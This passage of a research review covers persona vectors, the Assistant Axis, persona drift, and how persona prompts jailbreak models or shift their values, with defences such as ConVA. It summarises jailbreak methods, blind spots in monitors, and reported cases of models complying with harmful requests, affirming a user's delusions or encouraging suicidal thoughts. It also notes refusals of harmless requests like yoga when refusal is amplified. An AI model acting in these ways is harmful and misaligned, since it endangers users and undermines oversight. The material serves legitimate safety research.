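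GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character at all. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations across a role's answers to get its role vector. They counted fully and partly played versions of the same role separately and dropped roles with too few usable answers, leaving 377 to 463 vectors per model. They also recorded the model's answers to the same questions when it responded as itself.

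Next they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the first direction had fantastical characters at one end, such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, and sober professionals at the other, such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. The order of the roles along it was very similar in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale from one extreme role to the other, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine directions it was near the middle, at least 0.27 from either end.

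This led the team to define the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average of all fully played role vectors

The table gives an invented example with three roles.

| Character | Activations | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | (5, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Consultant | (4, 3, 2) | 4 |
| Angel | (1, 4, 2) | 1 |
| Demon | (1, −4, 2) | 1 |

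The three roles average (2, 1, 2). Subtracting this from the Assistant's (5, 1, 2) gives (3, 0, 0), so the axis runs along the first entry. A character's position is its projection onto this axis. A consultant lies close to the Assistant, while an angel and a demon are both far away.

In the real models, the axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer, so the two methods found similar directions. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models because roles might not always differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant. They also compared the axis with vectors for 240 traits. Vectors for traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards the Assistant, while those for traits such as "enigmatic" and "subversive" pointed away from it.

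The axis captures only part of what a model computes. The main directions in this space of characters explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat messages. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording of the conversation.

### Moving a model along the axis

The correlation between the axis and the roles could be a coincidence, so the team changed the activations directly. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because models usually play these while still describing themselves as AI. In one test, they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that it was a language model from Alibaba, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

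Steering all three models away from the Assistant made them take on other identities more readily, though Qwen tended to invent a human life and Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. Stronger steering often produced an unprompted mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the Assistant makes models less likely to play other characters, so it can serve as a defence.

Part of the axis already exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, applied it to the versions from before post-training, and had these complete sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the models describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters in the pre-training text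 and added facts such as its being an AI.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) dates this process more closely for individual traits. It took vectors for traits such as "evil" from snapshots of Olmo 3 7B during pre-training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Most vectors for evil from the first 2.1 trillion tokens had no reliable effect, but every one from 2.9 trillion tokens onwards had one. The effect was strongest for vectors from about 6 trillion tokens, and about a third as strong for those from the end of pre-training, at 13 trillion. So the model has a direction for evil well before anyone trains it to be good, and the finished model still responds to that direction.

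The axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt it in 30 other languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains little of the gap, since two separate runs in Swahili agreed with each other at 0.886. A Swahili conversation's position on the English axis would therefore be only loosely related to the model's default character in Swahili.

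### The Assistant under the costume

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a persona replaces the Assistant or the Assistant keeps working underneath. The study used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and analyzed its activations with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks activations down into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. The model replied to emotional messages as itself, replied to them in one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote stories about characters.

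After heavy filtering, 225 features remained at the middle of three layers. The Assistant shared 44 of them with the roles but only seven with the stories. The features that produce typical Assistant behaviour were weaker in the roles and absent from the stories. Amplifying some of the earliest of these features made the Assistant interrupt a role it was already playing to comment on how it would play the character. A character in a story is therefore further from the Assistant than a character the model plays, even if a prompt gives both the same personality.

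These four roles are mild, and the recorded replies were only 50 tokens long. A model playing a hostile persona over a long conversation might keep less of the Assistant character.

Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached Assistant from a model immersed in a role or story, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. These features sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion to the plain Assistant, and the replies became odd and theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B entered it gradually over several turns. Danilov and colleagues suggest that the state corresponds to the movement along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues observed in conversations without a persona prompt.

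### Drift without a persona prompt

Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. To measure it, they had another model play the user in 100 conversations each about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three simulated users (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) in case one of them wrote unusual messages. The tested model had no system prompt.

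The models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This pattern held for all three models with all three simulated users.

A model's position on the axis depended largely on the user's latest message. The researchers converted each user message into numbers that represent its meaning and tried to predict from these where the model's next answer would fall. The messages explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from one answer to the next. Drift may look gradual because the user's messages change gradually.

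Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the Assistant persona. Models moved away from it when users pushed them to reflect on their own nature, demanded that they describe their experience, asked for a particular writer's voice or revealed distress.

A persona can fade for the same reason. In one conversation, the first message made Qwen an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Qwen's position moved away from the Assistant end, then moved further when the user asked about the broker's background, and moved back when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, Qwen was back in its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently helped with earlier ones.

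Other conversations ended badly though nobody was trying to cause harm. A simulated user discussing AI consciousness with Qwen mentioned that relatives were worried about them. Qwen, by then far from its usual position, assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In a conversation with a user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. These are single conversations with simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

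### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm. They gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it an unrelated harmless question, and recorded where its answer fell on the axis. They then continued the conversation with a harmful request. Ten harmless questions per role gave 2,750 starting points, and they followed each with 440 harmful requests.

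The model complied with the harmful request more often the further its first answer was from the Assistant. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between starting points. Much of the rest depends on the role itself. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

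In the invented table, the angel and the demon both have a position of 1 because the axis measures only the first entry. In the second entry, one has 4 and the other −4. The Assistant Axis comes from averaging over all the roles, good and bad, so moral differences between them largely cancel out. The axis therefore mostly measures how different a character is from the Assistant, whether that character is wicked, saintly or an animal such as a whale.

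Closeness to the Assistant is therefore more informative than distance. Models near the Assistant end of the axis rarely gave harmful answers. Models far from that end can give them, but their position doesn't predict whether they will. A monitor based on the axis would flag a model playing a kindly ghost in a child's bedtime story as well as one playing a terrorist, so an operator would need another signal to tell the two apart.

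Such a signal may exist. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) built vectors for personas related to deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in two small Llama models. The main direction along which these vectors varied separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, and the default assistant lay near the harmless group. The contrast with the Assistant Axis probably comes from the choice of personas, because the main direction reflects whatever varies most among them, such as strangeness in a set of mostly strange and ordinary roles or honesty in a set picked for dishonesty.

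### Reading a trait before the answer

The harm test applies only after the model has answered. A warning before it writes anything would be more useful, and the usual tool for this is a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), whom Lu and colleagues credit with the method, find this direction from a description of the trait. They use the vectors to monitor and steer a model's character and to detect changes caused by further training.

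Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the idea to the system prompts that people write for their own chatbots. For each of eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and hallucination (making up facts), Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts and 40 test situations. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, responded to every situation under each prompt, giving 400 answers per trait. GPT-4.1-mini removed the answers that didn't show the intended trait. The team then computed the average activations for each side of the pairs and subtracted one average from the other to get the trait's persona vector.

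The researchers scored each new system prompt by projecting the activations at its last token onto each vector, before the model had seen a question. For most traits, the score rose steadily with the strength of the trait written into the prompt, but for hallucination the relationship was weak. This may be because a prompt can ask for warmth directly, but whether a model invents facts also depends on whether it knows the answer.

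The test shows that the activations reflect what the prompt asks for, but not that they predict what the model will do, because it compared the activation scores with the wording of the prompts and not with ratings of the model's answers. The same problem affects the finding that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits in their own chatbots, because the activation scores were the standard of correctness.

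*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) comes closer to predicting harm. It gave three models harmful requests, with and without a trait in the system prompt, and compared the activations at the last token before the answer. Many traits moved the activations along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model represented the same request as more or less harmful depending on the assigned trait. Four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of these shifts, and related traits caused similar ones. A monitor would therefore need to watch only a few directions, even if users invent thousands of personas.

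Even a good internal measure of a trait may miss behaviour that people associate with it. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, steered Qwen2.5-7B with persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then tested whether it would try to talk users into false or harmful claims without being asked. The steered models showed the traits but didn't consistently make more attempts to persuade. The hallucination vector raised the rate of attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, but all three vectors lowered the rate slightly on several other topics. Fine-tuning the same model on evil answers raised the rate on conspiracy theories from 23% to 70%, so the evil vector captured only part of what the model learned from examples of an evil character.

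A trait may also have distinct subtypes. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, sycophancy split into two clusters, and detectors trained on one worked poorly on the other. Deception showed no clear split.

A score taken at the end of the system prompt also can't account for the user's messages, which best predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis. A business could use such a score to check whether its chatbot's instructions invite flattery, but the score wouldn't detect a user who leads the chatbot into a discussion of its inner life ten messages later.

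### Obedience and character

Han and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both describe a prompt's effect as movement along straight directions that already exist in the model, and both show that adding such a direction by hand changes behaviour in a similar way to a prompt. They also find that very different prompts have a common effect. Prompts for different values all add a tendency to comply, and prompts for different characters all move the model away from the Assistant.

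Making a model compliant and moving it out of its usual character may be different effects. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by contrasting prompts for and against compliance, and compared it with an Assistant Axis from the same models. The cosines were +0.10 and +0.13, against less than 0.05 for random directions, so the two directions are related but close to right angles. The cosines would be negative if becoming compliant meant moving away from the Assistant. Instead, the compliant persona lies slightly towards the Assistant, which fits how developers train the Assistant to do what people ask.

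Steering along the compliant direction also made both models refuse harmful requests less often. A model can therefore become less safe without moving far along the Assistant Axis, and a monitor that measures only movement along that axis could miss the change.

This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because Zhong and Li derived their compliant direction from prompts that explicitly ask for compliance, while Han and colleagues derived their shared direction by subtracting trained values from prompted ones. The two directions may or may not be the same. Neither team compared its direction with the other's, and their main experiments used different models.

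Neither team studied prompts that tell the model to reject a stated value. All 500 value prompts asked the model to favour the target value. If the shared direction represents compliance, a prompt to reject a value should activate it too, and the part specific to the value should reverse. The first prediction is plausible, but the second is less certain, because a character who despises tradition talks about it constantly, so the activations might still represent tradition strongly even while the answer attacks it. Lu and colleagues included some roles that would reject common values, such as the narcissist and the saboteur, but they didn't measure which values the answers favoured.

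The choice of models also limits both studies. The largest model in either has 70 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues note that none of theirs was a frontier model or used extended reasoning before answering. A reasoning model writes a long text between the prompt and the answer, and a persona's effect could grow or fade during that text.

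## How do persona attacks on values relate to jailbreaks?

A persona prompt can jailbreak a model, getting it to answer a request it would normally refuse. It can also attack the model's values, using negative guidance to change which values the model favours when it answers an ordinary question. The same persona can do both, so the difference depends largely on the question that follows it.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prohibited request by submitting a modified version of it. The attacker types into a chat window and can't see the model's weights or edit the system prompt. An attack on values needs no prohibited request. Shen and colleagues distinguish their persona tests from jailbreaking for this reason, since the harm they study comes from combining a persona with a contested topic. They add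 that jailbreaks can make a model's later behaviour unsafe, whereas their tests cover only the immediate answer.

| | Jailbreak | Attack on values |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt attacks | A refusal | A disposition, such as favouring security over excitement |
| Is the request itself malicious? | Yes | Usually not |
| Who writes the prompt? | A user trying to get around safety training | A user, or the business that controls the system prompt, sometimes with no bad intent |
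| How do researchers score success? | Share of requests that get an on-topic or harmful answer | Whether the answer favours the target value, or how harmful and how faithful to the persona it is |
| Would refusing be right? | Usually | Usually not |

The last row matters most for defences. A refusal is a good answer to a request for help with ransomware, but it is useless to Sarah when she asks how to spend her bonus, whatever persona the model is playing.

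Scoring methods for jailbreaks are also harder to apply to attacks on values. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts answers into five classes (rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful) by how far they fulfil the intent of the original malicious request. An answer can therefore contain harmful text and still count as a failed jailbreak. An attack on values has no malicious request to compare the answer with, so a judge has to decide from the answer itself whether it violates the specified values.

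Loose scoring can inflate jailbreak figures a lot. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used two automated judges to rate 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. The judges gave one type an 86% success rate on Alibaba's Qwen1.5 14B, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had often just repeated the question.

### Persona jailbreaks belong to both groups

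Lu and colleagues measured how well personas work as jailbreaks, using 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question sampled from an existing jailbreak dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. The personas are characters likely to go along with the request. The three open models gave harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time with the persona in the system prompt, and between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time when they received the same questions without a persona.

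These prompts try to get past a refusal by targeting the value behind it, since the character approves of what the Assistant would object to. Some pairs of persona and question are hard to place in either column of the table. In one, the model plays an author who wants women subordinated, and the question is how institutions should allow for women's supposed limitations. Answering requires no dangerous information, and the harm is entirely in the opinion. Other pairs ask for practical help with a crime.

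The rates describe strong prompts under favourable conditions. The dataset's personas were chosen for their likely compliance and placed in the system prompt, which an attacker in Wei and colleagues' sense can't change. The rates therefore fit a careless or hostile operator better than an ordinary user of someone else's chatbot, although Lu and colleagues recorded an insider-trading conversation in which a persona in the user's first message also worked.

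### Instructions against safety

The oldest of the main explanations is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. Wei and colleagues argue that a jailbreak succeeds when refusing would also mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless by itself. Role-play fits this explanation well, since models are supposed to follow instructions to play a character.

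They proposed a second failure mode, mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form that its safety training never included. Attacks based on the two failure modes succeeded on more than 96% of the test requests, and on all 32 that came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The models tested were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so these percentages are out of date.

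Wei and colleagues' explanation has held up better than their numbers. They predicted that making models larger wouldn't remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objectives. That prediction was about the training methods used in 2023, which developers have since changed.

Competing objectives explain attacks on values less well than they explain jailbreaks. If a prompt tells a model to answer Sarah as a hedonist would, the instruction conflicts with no safety objective, so the model follows it. A conflict arises only when staying in character would mean demeaning someone or encouraging a crime. The lack of conflict may be why the models in Zhang and colleagues' dilemmas followed their assigned roles so consistently.

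### Refusal as a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used the same kind of subtraction that produces a value vector:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

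They took the averages over the tokens that the chat format places between the user's message and the answer, when the model has read the whole request but not yet replied. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

Removing the direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Google model refused to give the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So strengthening the direction produces refusals with invented reasons, even when nothing in the request is harmful.

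*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, rather than a single one. It covered 11 kinds, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the question is too vague. Refusals on safety and content-policy grounds resembled each other more than the rest. Yet steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a common core of refusal features, with further features that shape the style of each kind. A developer's choice of refusal direction therefore matters little for a defence.

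### Recognizing harm and still answering

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the answer, in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

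When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the instruction mostly resembled those of harmful requests it refused. By the last token before the answer, the representation resembled those of harmless requests it answered. The earlier position therefore seems to encode a judgement of harm, and the later one a decision about refusing.

To check this, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, the correct answer is no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to yes, but steering along the refusal direction did not. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact.

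Role-play appears to work in a similar way. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They put both through the models plainly and again inside a role-play setting. At each point in the text they subtracted the harmless activations from the harmful ones, then measured how much of the plain difference survived in role-play:

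score = (role-play difference · plain difference) / (length of plain difference)²

The dot is the same multiply-and-add step as in a projection. A score near 1 means the difference along that direction is about as strong as without role-play, and a score near 0 means little of it is left. Suppose the plain difference at the request is (0, 3) and the role-play difference is (0.4, 2.7). The score is 8.1 / 9 = 0.9. If the plain difference where the answer begins is (2, 0) and the role-play difference is (0.5, 0.3), the score is 1 / 4 = 0.25. These numbers are invented, but the researchers found the same pattern when role-play overturned a refusal. The models still separated harmful from harmless at the request, but the separation faded just before they answered.

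To test whether the fading was only a side effect, the team added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, and the models refused again. They also split each role-play setting into its persona, scenario and closing instructions. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect combined with the others. It is therefore hard to judge how dangerous a persona is without knowing the rest of the prompt, which is a reason to doubt any filter that rates personas one at a time.

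### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Ball and colleagues reach a partly different result. For each type of jailbreak, including role-play, odd formats and strings of gibberish, they averaged the change in activations when the jailbreak was added to a plain harmful request. Although these types of prompt look very different, the resulting vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

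The researchers then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it answered prompts that had already jailbroken it. The table gives the average share of these attacks that still succeeded. For the third column, the researchers first removed the part of each vector that lies along a harmfulness direction. For the last column, they subtracted a random vector of equal length instead.

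| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A vector built from one type of jailbreak stopped most attacks of other types. Noise alone stopped between 29% and 43% of the attacks (last column), sometimes by making the answer miss the question, but the jailbreak vectors did far better.

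Removing the harmfulness part of the vectors eliminated much of the effect in three of the four models. A weaker signal of harm therefore seems to be a large part of what the attacks have in common, but not all of it, since the reduced vectors still outperformed the random one. Jailbreaks that lowered the signal more also didn't consistently succeed more often. One persona jailbreak, which gives the model a malicious character, succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen while lowering the signal comparatively little. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize such a request as harmful and still follow the instruction, which again points to competing objectives as the explanation.

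Chowdhury and colleagues found that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests remains when measured at the request, and Ball and colleagues found that the harm signal drops. These results are compatible because the first team measured the gap between the signals for harmful and harmless requests, and the second measured the level of the signal. Suppose that a harmful request has a harm signal of 5 and a matching harmless request has a signal of 1. If role-play lowers both by 2, the harmful request's signal falls to 3, but the gap is still 4. A persona that makes every request seem slightly less harmful would have this effect.

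### What the model infers about its user

The persona in a prompt can be the user's instead of the model's. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether how a model perceives the user changes what it will answer, using Meta's Llama 2 13B chat and 100 harmful requests. Llama refused all of the original requests, so the researchers had another model reword them to sound less obviously harmful. Llama then answered, or at least showed willingness to answer, 39% of the reworded requests.

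Researchers built steering vectors for user traits, such as selfish, altruistic, curious and law-abiding, and applied them at one middle layer. Steering the model's picture of the user away from "selfish" raised the share of answered requests to 52%, compared with about 42% when they steered directly against refusal. Instructing the model to comply had almost no effect. Ordinary users can't steer a model's activations, though.

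Having users describe themselves worked much less well. Most unflattering self-descriptions made the model answer less, but of the flattering ones only "curious" clearly made it answer more. The researchers suspect that the model discounts users' praise of themselves. They note that adding any self-description tended to increase refusals, even on requests that the rewording had made harmless.

To see why the model's view of the user mattered, the researchers fed the steered activations back into the model and had it describe the motives behind each request. When they subtracted the "selfish" persona from the activations, the model interpreted requests more charitably. For example, it described a request for misinformation as a thought experiment meant to teach critical thinking. This resembles weakening the model's signal that a request is harmful, except that the change comes through its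 view of the user.

The experiment is small. It mainly covers one model, with preliminary checks on Google's Gemma 7B, and the rise from 39% to 52% is a difference of 13 requests. Human raters agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small gaps between conditions mean little.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues think that a model's decision to answer a dangerous request should not depend on the user's attributes. That seems right for the worst requests, but it is less clear for a question about drug doses, where a nurse and an anonymous teenager might reasonably get different answers. The traits in the study also overlap with Schwartz's values (selfishness with power and hedonism, obedience to the law with conformity), so a profile that describes only a user's values, written to get better advice, could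 change what the model refuses.

### Would a jailbreak defence stop an attack on values?

Defences against jailbreaks mostly won't protect a model's values, even though personas can be used for both kinds of attack. The common defences detect harmful requests or strengthen refusals, and an attack on values often involves neither a harmful request nor a refusal.

*DoubtProbe* (2026) describes two large families of defence that need no access to a model's internals. One trains guard models and input classifiers on collections of known attacks. These miss new kinds of attack, and widening their coverage tends to make them reject more harmless requests. The other uses a language model to judge the prompt, or adds safety instructions while the model runs. An input classifier has nothing to detect in a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues turned a harm signal into a detector that performed about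 as well as Meta's purpose-built Llama Guard 3 8B across several jailbreak methods, but it would probably miss such a request too. A filter on the model's answers is more likely to catch a demeaning answer, but it would still pass advice that had only switched from favouring prudence to favouring pleasure.

Defences that strengthen refusal have a different problem. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 3 (an invented threshold), and that a defence adds a fixed amount to that value for every request.

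| Request | Undefended | Defence adds 1.5 | Defence adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside a persona | 2 (answers) | 3.5 (refuses) | 5 (refuses) |
| Sarah's dilemma under a hostile persona | 0.5 (answers) | 2 (answers) | 3.5 (refuses) |
| The benefits of yoga | 0.5 (answers) | 2 (answers) | 3.5 (refuses) |

The moderate defence stops the jailbreak but not the attack on Sarah's dilemma. The strong defence makes the model refuse to answer both Sarah and anyone who asks about yoga. Neither defence makes the advice favour the value that the persona rejects, so neither would improve the control success rate for that value. A defence that added the push only when it detected harm would not affect the yoga question, but it would not affect Sarah's either.

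The usual tests would not reveal the gap. *TERM* (2026), a recent defence that changes activations, compares answers to harmful requests, which the model should explicitly refuse, with answers to harmless ones, which it should give without irrelevant warnings. In its published examples, the defended model refuses all four harmful requests, including one where the undefended model had accepted a jailbreak persona. But if a hostile persona turned the model's advice on a harmless dilemma against the target value, a test like this would count the answer as a success, because the model neither refused nor gave an irrelevant warning.

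Strengthening refusal may not be enough to counter the persona, even when the request is malicious. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied role-play attacks on models not built on the transformer design that most chatbots use. In these models, the persona added a separate direction to the activations that pointed partly against refusal. Strengthening refusal alone left 38.0% of attacks successful, removing the persona direction alone left 79.5%, and doing both left 17.5%. In the transformers the study compared, the persona direction lined up with refusal instead, so removing it may not be necessary there.

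Only one half of that defence, removing the persona direction, has some chance of working on values, because it acts on the character regardless of the question. The jailbreak vectors from Ball and colleagues might work for a related reason, if they contain some of the general tendency to comply that Han and colleagues found in prompts for different values, but they have only been tested on harmful requests. Both methods would also weaken legitimate personas, such as a villain in an operator's game, and would weaken positive guidance along with negative.

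The method behind these repairs transfers to other values more readily than the specific directions do. Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal by measuring what role-play had removed from the model's activations and adding it back. They found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. To protect a value such as security or benevolence, someone could instead contrast answers that express the value with answers that don't, and add that difference back.

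## Can an internal intervention reverse a prompt that tells the model to violate a value?

An internal intervention can probably reverse a prompt to violate a value in a small model on simple questions, but the main experiment doesn't show how much harm the prompt did without the intervention. Jin and colleagues ran that experiment with their method, Controlled Value Vector Activation (ConVA). For each of Schwartz's ten values, ConVA finds a direction in the model's activations and estimates how strongly the activations express the value. It then adds just enough of the direction to raise the estimate to a set level, without changing the weights or the prompt.

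### Sentence pairs with matching contexts

The easy way to get example text for a value vector is to ask a language model for 100 sentences that promote security and 100 that resist it. When Jin and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. The words "online", "digital" and "financial" were common in the sentences promoting security and rare in those resisting it.

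A classifier trained on such sentences can separate them by topic, so the direction it learns would partly represent "about computers and money". Steering a model along that direction might make it recommend stronger passwords to someone who asked about leaving a stable job.

To avoid this, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write the sentences in pairs. GPT-4o first wrote a sentence in which someone acts on the value, then one in which the person does the opposite, keeping the situation and grammar as similar as possible. An invented pair for security is "Maria kept her savings in the bank so that her family would be safe" and "Maria put her savings into a friend's start-up so that her family could live more freely".

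The instructions also required the second sentence to justify the person's behaviour without hinting that it was wrong. This helps counter personas because the negative examples then sound like statements from people who reject the value with conviction.

GPT-4o wrote 100 sentence pairs per value, 25 for each combination of first or third person with statement or question. For security, 17 of the 25 most frequent words were now on the lists for both the value and its opposite, including "financial" and "family". The words on only one list were mostly about security itself, such as "safe" and "secure" on one and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other. Three labellers checked 200 of the sentences and found that 95% to 99% fitted the value or its opposite.

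ConVA's pairs also avoid the weakness of Han and colleagues' vectors, whose negative examples could be about another topic. Both sentences in a ConVA pair concern security, so the classifier has to learn the difference between supporting and opposing it.

Matching the contexts may leave another bias in place. *VIAS* (2026) steers models towards values that an organization wants its chatbot to follow, such as confidentiality. When the contrasting texts varied all the values at once, or came from synthetic data for each value, the resulting directions aligned with a shared axis that separates complying from violating, which made it harder to control one value at a time. *VIAS* therefore uses contrasting texts that differ in a single value and keeps the rest of the scenario fixed.

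ConVA's sentence pairs also hold the scenario fixed, but in every pair, whatever the value, one person upholds something and the other resists it, so the vectors might share this contrast. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the vectors for security and self-direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51, as high as the one for security and tradition, although Schwartz's theory puts security and self-direction in opposing groups. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans. The shared contrast could produce the same overlap, and their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

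### From a classifier to a value vector

At each layer, the researchers train a linear classifier on the activations that the model computes for the sentences:

score = w · a + b

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Here a is the list of activations, w lists one weight per activation, and b is a constant. A score of 0 means a 50% probability that the text expresses the value, and a score of 2.94 means 95%. Training adjusts w and b until sentences that express the value get probabilities near 100% and their counterparts near 0%.

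The value vector is w scaled to length 1:

v = w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) has length 2, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score rises fastest in this direction, so a push along v changes the activations less than a push along any other direction that has the same effect on the score.

ConVA steers only the layers where the classifier labels more than 90% of held-out sentences correctly. It leaves out the last five layers because steering them made the text less fluent. Jin and colleagues suspect that these layers arrange the words of the answer and no longer process the value.

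The researchers checked the vectors by looking up which words each one makes more likely. In Llama-3-8B, the hedonism vector raised the likelihood of "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet", and the achievement vector raised that of "perseverance". The power vector raised the likelihood of "politician", but otherwise mostly of unrelated fragments and words such as "however". These vectors came from layer 31 of a 32-layer model, a layer ConVA doesn't steer, so the check is only indirect evidence about the vectors used for steering.

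### How hard to push

Many steering methods add the same amount of a direction every time. ConVA calculates the smallest push that raises the probability to a chosen target, P0. If the push is ε, the new activations are a + εv, and they have to satisfy

w · (a + εv) + b ≥ ln(P0 / (1 − P0))

The right-hand side is the score that corresponds to P0. On the left, w · v equals ‖w‖, so the push adds ε‖w‖ to the original score. Solving for the smallest ε gives

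ε = (target score − current score) / ‖w‖

If the current score already exceeds the target, ε is 0 and ConVA leaves the activations alone.

Suppose P0 is 0.95, so the target score is ln(19) ≈ 2.94, and ‖w‖ is 2. The scores before steering in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Score before | Probability before | Push ε | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive guidance | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
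| No guidance | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| Negative guidance | −1.5 | 0.18 | 2.22 | 2.94 | 0.95 |

The negative prompt lowers the score by 2 compared with no guidance, and ConVA pushes harder by exactly enough to offset this, so both cases end at the same score. A method that always pushed by 1.22 would raise the score under the negative prompt only to 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72.

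This explanation of how ConVA cancels a negative prompt follows from the formula, not from a result that Jin and colleagues report. They don't give classifier scores under negative prompts, so those prompts may have worked mainly along other directions.

Activations with equal scores can also differ, because the persona's effects in other directions remain. Later layers can draw on the persona in the input again. ConVA deals with this by repeating the calculation for every token at every steered layer, with a separate classifier for each layer. If one layer undoes part of the previous steering, the next calculation compensates.

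The formula sets no upper limit on the push. In the example, a harsher prompt with a score of −6 would need a push of 4.47, almost four times the push needed with no guidance. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models' values in multi-turn conversations, and the text degraded more as the steering got stronger. A hostile user might therefore fail to turn the model against a value but still make its answers worse.

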